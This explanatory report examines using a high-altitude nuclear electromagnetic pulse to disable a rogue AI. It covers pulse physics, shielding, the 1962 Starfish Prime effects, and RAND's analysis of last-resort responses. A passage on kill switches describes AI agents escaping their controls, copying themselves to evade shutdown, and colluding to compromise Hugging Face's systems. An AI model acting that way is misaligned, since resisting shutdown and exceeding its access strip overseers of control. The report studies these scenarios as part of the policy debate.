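# High-altitude electromagnetic pulse as a weapon against a hostile AI, and what it would cost the people who used it

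## What is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and why would anyone use one against an AI?

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is the burst of electric and magnetic fields that reaches the ground when a nuclear weapon explodes above about 30 km. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, a technical report on the US power grid, uses that threshold. People below would feel no blast, shock or radiation, according to a study of threats to the grid from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The fields do little to the human body, but they affect electronics and anything attached to long wires. Because a burst in space has a clear line to the ground for hundreds of kilometres around, it affects a whole region at once. In 1962, a US nuclear test called Starfish Prime disturbed electrical equipment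 in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away.

Governments and utilities have mostly thought of HEMP as something an enemy might use against them. More recently, a few people who write about the risks of AI have asked whether a government might choose to use it, accepting the harm to its own population, to stop an AI that nobody could switch off. The fullest published treatment is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American think tank RAND. It sets out what would have to be true for the idea to make sense.

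### The pulse and what it does to electronics

Engineers divide the pulse into three parts by order of arrival. The first, E1, peaks in about five nanoseconds (billionths of a second), ends within about a microsecond, and is strong enough to damage electronics. E2 follows and lasts up to about a second. It resembles nearby lightning but covers a wide area at once. Power and telephone companies already protect their equipment against lightning, so E2 matters mainly where E1 has just destroyed the protective devices. E3 is much slower. The after-effects of the explosion distort the Earth's magnetic field for tens or hundreds of seconds, which drives currents through long power lines much as a severe solar storm does. These currents might overheat a large transformer, but E3 would not affect a laptop running on its battery, because it has no long wire attached.

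The pulse's intensity, or field strength, is measured in volts per metre (V/m) or kilovolts per metre (kV/m). The usual benchmark for E1 is a peak of 50 kV/m, although most of the ground beneath a burst would receive much less.

A field can harm a circuit only by driving voltages and currents into the wiring, which engineers call coupling. For a short conductor lying along the field, the voltage is roughly the field strength multiplied by the length. Vermeer, who takes most of his engineering from Savage and colleagues, gives the example of a 1 cm antenna in the benchmark field, which would pick up 500 volts (50,000 V/m × 0.01 m). That could be enough to ruin a small component connected to it; a modern processor core runs on about one volt. But the surge lasts less than a microsecond and so short a conductor collects little energy, so the voltage alone doesn't determine whether the component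 survives. Longer wires pick up more of the pulse, so a device attached to a long cable is in more danger than one with no cable. The risk also depends on the wire's angle to the field, the device's design, and whether the device was running at the time.

The pulse can cause upset or damage in electronics. Upset is a temporary malfunction that a reset or restart fixes. Damage is a permanent failure that requires repairing or replacing the equipment. For most owners, the difference is cost and inconvenience. It matters more when the target is an AI, because a server that has only been upset will restart, and the software it was running can restart with it.

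Shielding is the reduction of the field by metal, concrete or other material. Engineers measure it in decibels (dB), on a logarithmic scale:

$$S = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{E_{\text{outside}}}{E_{\text{inside}}}\right)$$

Shielding of 20 dB reduces field strength tenfold, and 40 dB reduces it a hundredfold. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 dB. Vermeer takes this figure from *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), issued by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Masonry and concrete provide less. Inside the metal-sided building, the benchmark pulse falls from 50 kV/m to 5 kV/m, and the 1 cm antenna picks up 50 volts instead of 500.

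Hardening is protection added on purpose, unlike any shielding a metal warehouse happens to provide. It combines shielding with filters and surge arresters on the cables, since a cable that runs through the wall will otherwise carry the surge inside. According to WaterISAC's *EMP Shielding Best Practices for Critical Infrastructure*, a notice for water utilities, the US Department of Homeland Security recommends gathering the most urgent equipment into racks, shelters, rooms or whole buildings with an electromagnetic barrier around them. Where an outage is tolerable, official advice quoted by Defense One (2022) allows owners to rely on restarting the system or repairing it with spare parts on hand.

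### "Burn all GPUs"

Large AI models already run on many machines in many places. Companies can turn off individual servers, but no single switch shuts them all down, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) warns that an AI trying to avoid shutdown would copy itself across whatever servers it could reach, faster than people could find the copies. Part of this has already happened. Axios describes an incident in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then overhauled its procedures for responding to such events.

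HEMP is appealing because it is indiscriminate, so whoever fired it would not need to know which machines in a region held the AI.

The idea goes back to an older argument about preventing dangerous AI from being built at all. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued that the first people to control an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches or exceeds humans across the board) would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run most large AI models), using nanomachines to find them. He explicitly did not recommend this, and chose the example partly so that he could answer a scandalised listener with "I don't actually advocate doing that". It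 was also a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would need.

In an online discussion of the phrase "pivotal act", one reader asked whether a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could do something very much like one. The reader called the question stupid, but it matters because Yudkowsky's argument depends on people being unable to perform a pivotal act today without the help of a very capable and therefore dangerous AI. Nuclear weapons already exist, so if a handful of them would be enough, that premise would be false.

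The respondent wrote that nobody really knows how well a pulse destroys electronics. The American defence establishment bought laptops designed to resist one during the Cold War, but this precaution may have been unnecessary. The respondent considered electronics with no long wires attached "almost certainly safe", but not grid transformers, pipelines or long fibre-optic cables (which depend on powered repeaters). A pulse might therefore leave the GPUs intact but cut off their electricity or the programmers' connection to their server farm.

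"Almost certainly" looks too strong, given that one centimetre of wire can pick up 500 volts at the benchmark field. But the respondent had identified a second way a pulse might work, by cutting off the chips' power. This wouldn't require any processor to fail, but the power would have to stay off for long enough to matter, and everybody else would lose it too.

Another objection in the same discussion was that people who did something on this scale by ordinary human means would unite the rest of the world against them and gain only a one-time delay. The commenter pointed out that only three or four chip factories in the world were relevant, so restricting the supply of new hardware might gain more time than destroying existing hardware.

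### From a comment thread to a RAND paper

In that exchange, the purpose of the pulse was to keep a dangerous AI from coming into existence. By 2025 the question had become what to do about one already at large. Vermeer cites a July 2025 CNBC article by Kevin Williams for the idea of HEMP as a last resort. The article is about why people should not count on a kill switch to save them from an AI takeover. In October RAND published *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote. It reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

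Vermeer's own paper followed in November. He told Vox that in conversations about such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or whether they would cause as many problems as they solved, and he wanted to know whether anyone could actually carry them out. Within weeks Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 436*, where he called it chilling and filed it under the question of how to fight a superintelligence.

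Vermeer defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss-of-control event, meaning that it operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. Because that definition would cover some fairly minor episodes, he restricts himself to the worst ones by assuming that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that somebody has determined that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. The AI he imagines is deeply connected to important systems, can act in the physical world as well as online, can keep going without human maintenance, and has goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale.

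Vermeer's analysis depends heavily on the second assumption. In a real emergency, people might spend most of the available time arguing over whether the threat was genuine, and Vermeer begins after that argument is over. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also leaves detection and verification aside, but he says that the most drastic responses would require extremely high confidence and concedes that it may be impossible to reach quickly.

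Vermeer then looks for responses that could reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. He examines HEMP, a shutdown of the global internet, and the release of specialised AI programs to starve the rogue AI of computing resources or hunt it down. HEMP is attractive on these tests because few other proposals would let one country produce a worldwide and possibly permanent effect so fast. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper, later gave HEMP a small place in his own scheme. His most severe class of response is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electrical power, accepting catastrophic collateral damage. A footnote considers the case where nobody can reach the people who control that infrastructure, and mentions HEMP as one possible way to cause the shutdown.

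The two tests also exclude many options. Vermeer sets aside local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he thinks these would probably be critical parts of any overall strategy. He briefly considered high-powered microwave weapons and physical strikes on power stations and computing facilities, but dropped them because they would be hard to scale up to the whole world. The paper is therefore not a ranking of all the ways to stop a rogue AI, since it discusses HEMP alongside two other extreme options and leaves out the milder ones that a government would presumably try first.

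He also narrows the plan by relying on E1 alone to destroy or disable electronics. He counts the harm that E3 might do to the grid mainly as collateral damage, but notes that future work might treat the loss of power as an intended effect, which is close to what the sceptical respondent had suggested online. A real attacker could not produce E1 without E3, because both come from the same explosion.

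For HEMP to be a viable option, in Vermeer's analysis, four conditions must all hold:

1. Enough of the important electronics on the ground must actually fail when the pulse reaches them at peak strength.
2. The United States must have enough suitable weapons, and the means to deliver them, to cover the targets.
3. The attack must do more harm to the AI's ability to achieve its objectives than to humanity's efforts to survive.
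4. Other nuclear powers must not respond with a massive nuclear attack of their own.

Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. If the pulse destroys nearly everything it touches, the electronics will almost certainly fail, but the defenders will lose more of their own hospitals, water pumps and telephones, and it will be harder to argue that the AI has suffered more than they have. If it destroys very little, both the defenders and the AI will keep most of what they depend on. Similarly, each additional weapon that extends the coverage also makes the launch look more like the opening of a nuclear war.

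## How does a nuclear burst in space put damaging voltages on wires on the ground?

Almost all of E1 comes from air at heights of roughly 20 to 40 km. Gamma rays from the explosion make that layer act like a radio antenna hundreds of kilometres across for a fraction of a microsecond. E3 comes from a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field and reaches equipment by a different route.

### How E1 forms

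In 1957 Hans Bethe estimated the E1 signal from a high-altitude burst by assuming that the electrons it knocked loose would travel in straight lines. According to Savage and colleagues, his estimate was far too low, and the 1962 tests drove some of the measuring instruments off scale. In the mid-1960s Conrad Longmire, and separately William Karzas and Richard Latter, corrected the theory by including the Earth's magnetic field, which bends the electrons' paths. The accepted explanation of E1 has four steps.

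1. The explosion releases gamma rays, which are photons of very high energy. They spread outward at the speed of light in a shell a few metres thick, and nothing in space stops them. They carry only about 0.1% of the explosion's energy.
2. The gamma rays heading downward reach air dense enough to hit. A gamma ray that strikes an air molecule knocks out an electron and gives it about half of its own energy. Physicists call this Compton scattering. On average the electrons fly on in the direction the gamma ray was going.
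3. A stream of electrons is an electric current, but a current pointing straight down does not radiate downward, so the field it makes stays in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field pushes the electrons sideways, all in the same direction, and this sideways current does radiate towards the ground.
4. The radiated wave and the gamma rays both move at the speed of light. The wave therefore enters each new layer of air just as the gamma rays are freeing electrons there, and every layer adds to it in step. Once the air has absorbed the gamma rays, the wave carries on to the ground like any other radio wave and weakens only with distance.

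The US government's benchmark for the result is a formula that Brouillette (2021), in *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks for Use in Assessing Susceptibilities*, a memo he wrote as Secretary of Energy, took over from an international standard:

$$E(t) = E_0\,k\,\left(e^{-at} - e^{-bt}\right)$$

Here $E_0$ is 50 kV/m, $k$ is 1.3, $a$ is 4 × 10⁷ per second and $b$ is 6 × 10⁸ per second. The $b$ term controls how fast the field rises, and the $a$ term controls how fast it falls. The field climbs from 10% to 90% of its peak in about 2.5 nanoseconds and stays above half its peak for 23 nanoseconds.

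The benchmark pulse has a lot of power but very little energy, about 0.115 joules per square metre in total. Savage and colleagues compare it with a 10-kilowatt FM radio station a mile away, which delivers the same amount every three minutes with no noticeable effect. The pulse is dangerous to electronics because it delivers that energy in tens of nanoseconds.

### Why a bigger bomb does not make a much bigger pulse

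Each Compton electron hits other air molecules, and one with a typical energy frees about 30,000 slower electrons. These free electrons make the air, normally an insulator, conduct electricity. The pulse's field sets the slower electrons moving, and their current opposes the current producing the pulse.

Hartnett (2024), in *The Karzas-Latter-Seiler Model of a High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse*, released an open-source version of the 1960s model that makes the balance easy to see. Leaving out constants and the weakening with distance, the field $E$ grows along its path according to

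$$\text{growth of } E \;\propto\; J - \sigma E$$

where $J$ is the sideways current of Compton electrons and $\sigma$ is the conductivity of the air. Growth stops when $E = J/\sigma$. Doubling the number of gamma rays roughly doubles $J$, but it also roughly doubles $\sigma$, so the ratio hardly moves. Engineers call this saturation, and it is why a single figure of about 50 kV/m can serve as a worst case.

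Explosive yield is a poor guide to E1. Nuclear weapons range from a few kilotons to tens of megatons, a factor of about ten thousand, yet Savage and colleagues estimate that maximum E1 varies only about tenfold among all known devices. A weapon with a higher yield doesn't always produce a stronger E1, because E1 depends on the small share of energy released as gamma rays, and nobody can work out that share from the yield alone.

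### E2 and E3

E2 is partly a weak continuation of E1. Some gamma rays scatter off air molecules and take effect later, and neutrons from the explosion produce more gamma rays when they strike the air. The benchmark peak is 100 V/m, 500 times weaker than E1. The US Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) treats the field as generally insignificant for equipment and rates the surge it causes on power lines as weaker than lightning's. It adds that utilities in places with few thunderstorms may have less protection.

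E3 has two stages. In the first, which engineers call E3A or "blast", the explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field. In the second, E3B or "heave", the hot debris rises through that field and distorts it again. The changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the ground, just as a moving magnet induces a voltage in a generator's coil. The electric field's strength depends on latitude and on how well the local ground conducts.

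The table gives the Department of Energy's figures for existing threats and the higher benchmark levels. Brouillette set the benchmarks at twice the currently assessed threat to allow for errors in the models and for changes over the 30 to 50 years that infrastructure lasts. The E3 timings follow from the formulas in his memo.

| Part | Peak, existing threat | Peak, benchmark | Time to peak | Duration |
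|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 25 kV/m | 50 kV/m | about 5 nanoseconds | above half its peak for 23 nanoseconds; over within about a microsecond |
| E2 | 50 V/m | 100 V/m | tens of nanoseconds | above half its peak for 0.7 milliseconds; fades within a second |
| E3A | 40 V/km | 80 V/km | about 0.8 seconds | reverses after about 3 seconds; mostly gone after 10 |
| E3B | 25 V/km | 50 V/km | about 25 seconds | reverses after about a minute; fades over about 3 minutes |

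E3 is measured in volts per kilometre. A field of 50 V/km is a millionth as strong as the E1 benchmark, but the voltage accumulates along a long transmission line. If the field averages 25 V/km along a 100 km line, the total is 2,500 volts, which drives 500 amperes through a circuit with a total resistance of 5 ohms. The current flows along the line and returns through the ground, provided the transformers at both ends are connected to earth. It changes so slowly that it is nearly direct current, and because the transformers are built for alternating current, it can overheat them or bring down the voltage of a whole region.

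The E3B field may reach its peak over only a small area. *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022), a study by the US power industry's research institute, EPRI, used a pattern in which the strongest field covered only about 1,000 km², an area some 36 km across. An alternative pattern from Los Alamos National Laboratory spread over a much larger region. EPRI concluded that how the field is distributed can matter as much as its peak strength, or more.

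### How far E1 reaches, and why it is so uneven

E1 travels in straight lines, so it reaches every place from which the burst would be above the horizon. Draw a line from the burst that just touches the Earth's surface. The touching point, the burst and the centre of the Earth form a right-angled triangle, which gives the distance along the ground from the point beneath the burst to the edge:

$$d = R \arccos\left(\frac{R}{R+h}\right)$$

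$R$ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and $h$ is the height of the burst. Starfish Prime exploded at 400 km, so

$$d = 6371 \times \arccos\left(\frac{6371}{6771}\right) \approx 6371 \times 0.345 \approx 2200 \text{ km}$$

Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, was well inside the circle the pulse reached. The circle covered about 15 million km², nearly twice the area of the contiguous United States. The pulse took 1.3 milliseconds to reach the sea directly below and 7.6 milliseconds to reach the edge. The difference is less than half a cycle of American mains electricity, so for practical purposes the pulse arrived everywhere at once. The sharp edge is a simplification used in the models, since a weak field extends some way over the horizon.

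The E1 field varies greatly inside the circle, mainly because of the third step in the E1 process. The magnetic field bends an electron's path most when the electron crosses it at a right angle, and not at all when the electron travels along it. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's field dips steeply into the ground towards the north, so the line of sight from the burst runs parallel to the magnetic field somewhere north of the point beneath the burst. E1 falls almost to zero there. It is strongest to the south, where the two lines cross at a wide angle. The strong region forms a curved band on a map, which is why engineers call these maps "smile diagrams". Hartnett's code shows the curve inverted for a burst over Sydney, because the Earth's field tilts the other way in the southern hemisphere.

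Towards the edge of the circle, the gamma rays have travelled farther and cross the atmosphere at a shallow angle, which makes the pulse weaker and longer and removes its highest frequencies.

Very few places therefore receive a field close to the headline figure. In an example from Savage and colleagues, the peak field averaged over the whole exposed area was 10.4% of the maximum. If the worst spot received 50 kV/m, the average would be 5.2 kV/m. A map with one circle over a continent shows where the pulse arrives, but almost nothing about where it is strong enough to do damage.

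### Is 50 kV/m the right number?

Jack Steinberger, a particle physicist at CERN, the European physics laboratory, checked the calculation, noting that it needed no expertise in nuclear weapons and that people were drawing large political conclusions from it. In *The electro-magnetic pulse produced by a nuclear bomb explosion* (2006), he started from the same physics as Longmire and as Karzas and Latter, but made his own estimates of the electron current and the conductivity of the air. He got peak fields of 27 kV/m for a line of sight 26 degrees from the vertical, 20 kV/m at 57 degrees and 6.2 kV/m at 78 degrees. The pulse lasted about eight times as long at 78 degrees as at 26. He also found that the peak field saturated, changing by less than a factor of two above a certain size of explosion.

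His highest figure, 27 kV/m, is about half the usual benchmark of 50 kV/m. It probably isn't the highest possible, because he fixed the angle between the magnetic field and the pulse's path at 45 degrees, and the angle is wider at the worst spot on the ground. But it is close to the 25 kV/m that the Department of Energy gives for existing threats, and to the nominal peak of 25 kV/m from Los Alamos that Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, compared with the 50 kV/m standard. These calculations didn't all assume the same explosion, so the agreement is loose.

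Others have argued that the standard figure is too high. In *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid*, Rabinowitz derived an upper limit from first principles that was significantly lower than the commonly presented values. *Radiative Reactions and Coherence Modeling in the High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* raises the possibility that modellers have left out the way the pulse's own field slows the electrons that produce it. Steinberger included a force of this kind and still got tens of kilovolts per metre.

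Measurements support this. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (2016) reports early fields of tens of kV/m from three of the American tests in 1962. For one high-altitude test, Savage and colleagues show a calculated signal that closely matches the recorded one after allowing for distortion by the instruments and the aircraft carrying them. The match covers only the frequencies the equipment could record.

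The mechanism therefore looks secure, but the peak field is uncertain by about a factor of two. Hartnett is more cautious about his own simplified code, which he expects to be right only to within a factor of ten. An engineer protecting a hospital should assume 50 kV/m, since guessing too high would only mean some unnecessary shielding, but a government counting on the pulse to disable an AI should assume 25 kV/m or less, because its attack could fail if the field is weaker than it planned for.

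### From field to voltage

For a wire much shorter than the pulse, the voltage is still roughly field strength times length, with a correction for the wire's angle:

$$V \approx E \, L \cos\psi$$

where $L$ is the wire's length and $\psi$ is the angle between the wire and the electric field. At 50 kV/m, 10 cm of wire lying along the field picks up 5,000 volts, ten times as much as the 1 cm antenna. Turn the wire 60 degrees away from the field and the voltage halves. At a right angle it drops to zero. The wires inside a computer point in many directions, so a single pulse will stress some circuits far more than others.

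This multiplication works only for wires up to a few metres long. E1 stays above half its peak for 23 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 7 metres, so the pulse has left one end of a long wire before any signal from the other end can arrive. The shape of the surge then depends on the pulse's direction. A pulse that strikes the whole wire side-on produces a low surge that takes a long time to drain off the ends. A pulse that sweeps along the wire keeps pace with the surge it has already created and adds to it, producing a tall, short spike. The highest spikes come from pulses travelling slightly off the line of the wire, because a wave's electric field is always at right angles to its direction of travel, and a pulse running exactly along the wire would have no field in that direction to drive a current.

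Beyond a certain length, resistance in the wire and losses in the ground cancel any gain from making the wire longer. Savage and colleagues put that length at about a kilometre. Steinberger put it at around 15 metres, the length of the pulse itself, but his argument seems to overlook the case in which the pulse and the surge travel together, so the longer figure is more convincing. On either estimate, E1 does not build up over hundreds of kilometres of power line, contrary to some popular accounts. Much shorter wires can still pick up large currents. Savage and colleagues calculated up to hundreds of amperes in a wire 100 metres long and 5 metres above the ground.

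The ground also affects the voltage by reflecting the pulse. The reflection reaches a wire 3 metres up no more than 20 nanoseconds after the original, while much of the original is still passing. The horizontal part of the field is reversed in the reflection, so it partly cancels the original. The vertical part keeps its direction and adds to the original, nearly doubling the field close to ground that conducts well. A cable along the floor therefore picks up less voltage than one running up a mast. A metre or two of soil over a buried cable protects it significantly.

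The Department of Energy describes two ways E1 can get into equipment. The field can act directly on the circuit boards, or outside cables can collect a surge and carry it in. Shielding reduces the direct effect. With 20 dB of shielding, the voltage picked up by 10 cm of internal wiring falls from 5,000 volts to 500. At a site that receives only the average field of 5.2 kV/m, the field behind the same shielding would be about 0.5 kV/m, and the wiring would pick up 52 volts.

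In practice the holes in a shield matter more than the thickness of its walls. A seam between two panels, a window or an air vent can let the field through. Horton reports that when EPRI tested control buildings at electrical substations, the best performer had metal on all six sides, including the floor.

Walls do not stop a surge that comes in along an unfiltered cable, and they help even less against E3, which acts on transmission lines that may be hundreds of kilometres long. E3 drives direct current through transformers, which distorts the normal alternating voltage, and the distortion can reach ordinary customers. The Department of Energy lists uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that keep computers running when the mains fails, among the equipment this distortion might disrupt or damage.

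## What did the 1962 tests damage, on the ground and in orbit?

Most direct evidence of how a high-altitude pulse affects ordinary equipment comes from a few tests in 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed the next year to stop exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and in space, so nobody has seen what the pulse does to a modern city. The best-documented damage on the ground is a few dozen failed fuses in Honolulu's streetlights. The damage in orbit was much worse, but it was caused by radiation rather than the pulse.

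### Starfish Prime and the Honolulu streetlights

On 9 July 1962 (about 11 p.m. on 8 July in Hawaii), the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific near Johnston Atoll, about 1,445 km from Honolulu. The next day's *Honolulu Advertiser* reported that the streetlights on Ferdinand Street and Kawainui Street went out at the instant of the flash. Burglar alarms also went off.

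Later accounts add that the pulse damaged a telephone company's microwave link and cut off calls between Kauai and the other islands. But Rabinowitz, who worked at the power industry's research institute, wrote that Hawaii's telephone, radio and television systems stayed in full operation. Those statements are hard to reconcile, and no one seems to have reconstructed the reported damage to the link in detail, as was done for the streetlights.

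That reconstruction comes from *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989), by a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The paper draws on notes that an investigator from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, made in Honolulu in about 1963, and on interviews with the foreman whose crew fixed the lights. The repair log lists 23 strings of lights repaired on 9 July, but it is probably incomplete, because each repair took about five minutes and the crews skimped on paperwork that day. The usual estimate is that about 30 strings failed, or roughly 1% of the island's streetlights. A severe storm typically knocked out about four strings.

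The lamps on each string were wired in series, so the same current passed through all of them. On residential side streets, an isolation transformer fed a separate low-voltage loop of about 20 lamps. A disk cutout, a fuse made of two small lead disks separated by thin plastic washers, was connected across the transformer's output. If a wire in the loop broke, the voltage would rise until a spark jumped between the disks and melted some of the lead, letting the current bypass the break.

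Every failure that night was in one of these cutouts. The pulse made the spark jump even though the loop was intact, so the current bypassed the lamps. None of the lamps burned out. The crews filed the lead disks clean and put them back.

Vittitoe estimated that the pulse could have delivered about 56 millionths of a joule to a cutout, enough to melt less than a millionth of a gram of lead. The streetlights' own transformer supplied most of the heat that melted the lead, once the spark had opened a path. A small surge can therefore start a failure that the equipment's normal power supply completes, which is one reason a running device may suffer more damage than one that is switched off.

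### Why one street's wires picked up so much

The Ferdinand Street loop was two parallel wires about 900 metres long and 37 cm apart, and it pointed almost straight at the explosion. The pulse therefore swept along the wires at nearly the same speed as the surge it was creating, and kept adding to it. In Vittitoe's model, the voltage between the two wires at the far end is roughly

$$V \approx \frac{\cos\psi + \cos\phi}{1 - \cos\psi\,\cos\phi}\;E\,d$$

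Here $\psi$ is the angle at which the pulse came down (10 degrees), $\phi$ is the horizontal angle between the wires and the pulse's path, $E$ is the horizontal part of the field and $d$ is the distance between the wires. The fraction is largest, about 130, when the wires point directly at the burst. It is 67 at Ferdinand Street's 9.8 degrees and about a tenth of its maximum at 30 degrees.

A colleague's calculation put the peak field at Honolulu at 5.6 kV/m, which would have produced 84,000 volts. But the reflection from the ground reached the wires 9.5 nanoseconds after the direct pulse and cancelled most of its horizontal part. The pulse took 38 nanoseconds to climb from 10% to 90% of its peak, so the most it could gain in the 9.5 nanoseconds that counted was about 1.3 kV/m, of which some 0.8 kV/m was horizontal:

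$$V \approx 67 \times 800 \times 0.37 \approx 20{,}000 \text{ volts}$$

Vittitoe then estimated how much of the surge reached the cutout. He halved the voltage to allow for a more realistic connection at the end of the line. He reduced it to 1,700 volts where the wires branched, and to 950 where the surge entered a narrower pair of wires inside a plastic pipe. The cutouts broke down at about 1,000 to 1,200 volts. The loop's normal supply of up to 750 volts could add to the surge or subtract from it, depending on when in the mains cycle the pulse arrived. He concluded that the surge was just about strong enough to break down a cutout, which would explain why some loops failed and most didn't.

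If the surge had been far too weak to spark a cutout, the most widely quoted case of EMP damage would have needed another explanation. A surge far above the threshold should have made many more loops fail than did.

But one step in the calculation looks wrong. The power in a surge is proportional to the square of its voltage. If half of the 10,000 volts bounced back at the junction and each of the three branches carried 1,700 volts, about two-thirds of the incoming power would be missing. To balance the power, each branch would have to carry about 5,000 volts, which would put about 2,800 volts at the cutout. That is well above the failure level, and fits better with Vittitoe's conference version of the same work, *Did high-altitude EMP (electromagnetic pulse) cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident* (1988), which put the voltages above the threshold. He also warned that the field estimate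 was good only to within a factor of two, and that he could not account for neighbouring wires. The calculation is strong evidence that the pulse could have sparked the cutouts, but it can't establish by what margin the voltage exceeded the failure level.

The directions of the other streets give only weak support. Vittitoe knew the direction of 11 of them, and seven lay within 10 degrees of an angle that would have favoured a large surge. Chance alone would give about five.

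Vittitoe also considered and rejected, for good reasons, the idea that the flash had triggered the photoelectric cells that switched the lights on at dusk. The cells had built-in delays of several seconds to several minutes so that headlights and lightning would not trigger them. An engineer watching from a hillside near Pearl Harbor also saw no lights go out, whereas a photocell fault should have turned off many at once.

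### Does Honolulu show that the pulse is weak?

Rabinowitz accepted that 10 to 30 cutouts had failed, but thought this showed how little the pulse could do. By his count, the pulse put out 1% to 3% of more than 10,000 streetlights. Crews soon restored them, and the electric company reported no broken power lines or opened circuit breakers. If the pulse did cause the failures, he argued, it was barely strong enough to disturb an antiquated system that often failed on its own. He also pointed out that Senate hearings in 1963 did not mention the streetlights, and suggested another explanation for the burglar alarms.

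His count may be low, since he assumed about 10 lamps on a string and Vittitoe's sources put the typical number at 20. More importantly, not every circuit could fail this way. Vittitoe cites a 1967 newspaper estimate that about two-thirds of the island's lighting used the vulnerable type of cutout. Perhaps only the loops running near 750 volts were close to sparking. Vittitoe speculated that if a tenth of the side-street loops were running at that voltage, the 30 failures would be about 15% of the susceptible circuits, but he had no records to check the guess.

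Rabinowitz and Vittitoe roughly agreed on the field strength. Rabinowitz's formula gives an upper limit of 3.2 kV/m at 1,440 km from a burst like Starfish Prime, while Vittitoe used 5.6 kV/m, with an uncertainty of a factor of two. They disagreed about what such a mild exposure implies for places that would receive a stronger pulse.

Honolulu was far from where the pulse was strongest, because it lay north-east of the explosion and the strongest E1 falls on the side nearer the equator. Even by Vittitoe's figure, the field there was about a ninth of the 50 kV/m benchmark and less than a quarter of the 25 kV/m that the Department of Energy gives for existing threats. He noted that the Earth's stronger magnetic field over the central United States would produce a larger pulse. A faster-rising pulse would also induce a higher voltage, because more of the field would arrive before the ground reflection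 cancelled it. He calculated that a rise in under 9 nanoseconds would have more than quadrupled the voltage at Ferdinand Street.

Much of Hawaii's electrical equipment in 1962 consisted of copper windings, relays and vacuum tubes, which can survive brief surges that would ruin a microchip. Some of it survived surprisingly well. Each streetlight had its own smaller cutout, and Vittitoe estimated that up to 140 amperes might have flowed in wires designed for 6.6. Two of his colleagues then fired pulses of 1,000 volts, at least five times the rated voltage, at 12 such cutouts. The pulses were too short to damage any of them.

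The effects in Honolulu therefore don't show whether a modern city would lose its electronics. Rabinowitz was right that a pulse passed over the city and left almost everything working, so exposure doesn't always destroy electrical equipment. But his conclusion that EMP is no worse for power systems than lightning needs other evidence, because Oahu is only about 70 km long and had no transmission lines long enough for E3 to build up its largest voltages.

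### The Soviet tests over Kazakhstan

The Soviet tests took place over land with much longer lines. *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010), a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, lists three 300-kiloton explosions over south central Asia in 1962: at 290 km on 22 October, 150 km on 28 October and 59 km on 1 November.

Later accounts describe blown fuses and burnt-out surge arresters on overhead telephone lines, and damage to a power cable buried 90 cm deep about 600 km away. E3 is the more likely cause of the cable damage, because soil gives considerable protection against E1. If these accounts are right, a weapon with about a fifth of Starfish Prime's yield damaged buried infrastructure, which Starfish Prime is not known to have done in Hawaii.

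Damage from the Soviet tests is much less well documented than the damage in Honolulu. Most of the detail emerged decades later from Russian specialists, and outsiders have had few repair logs or circuit diagrams to check it against. The reports are good evidence that a pulse can damage long lines, but it is hard to tell how many exposed lines kept working, so nobody can work out a failure rate.

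### The radiation belt

Starfish Prime did far more damage in space. The radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion emits fast electrons. At orbital heights there is too little air to stop them, and the Earth's magnetic field traps them. They spiral along the field lines, bouncing between north and south at nearly the speed of light, and drift eastward, forming a shell around the planet within hours. Every satellite whose orbit crosses the shell is irradiated on each pass, even if it was on the far side of the Earth when the bomb exploded.

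The physicist Nicholas Christofilos proposed this effect in 1957, and three small American tests confirmed it in 1958. Starfish Prime, which was vastly larger, raised the density of electrons in low orbit by many orders of magnitude, according to *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites*, a RAND report for the US Department of Homeland Security (Snyder, Putney and colleagues, 2025). The trapped electrons lasted about a year and a half on average.

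Conrad and colleagues counted 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or went up in the following weeks, and attributed damage on at least eight satellites to Starfish Prime. They describe these cases among others:

| Satellite | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite | Power fell too low 104 hours after the explosion; solar cells lost a quarter of their efficiency |
| Transit 4B, US navigation | Solar panels lost 22% of their output; stopped transmitting after 24 days |
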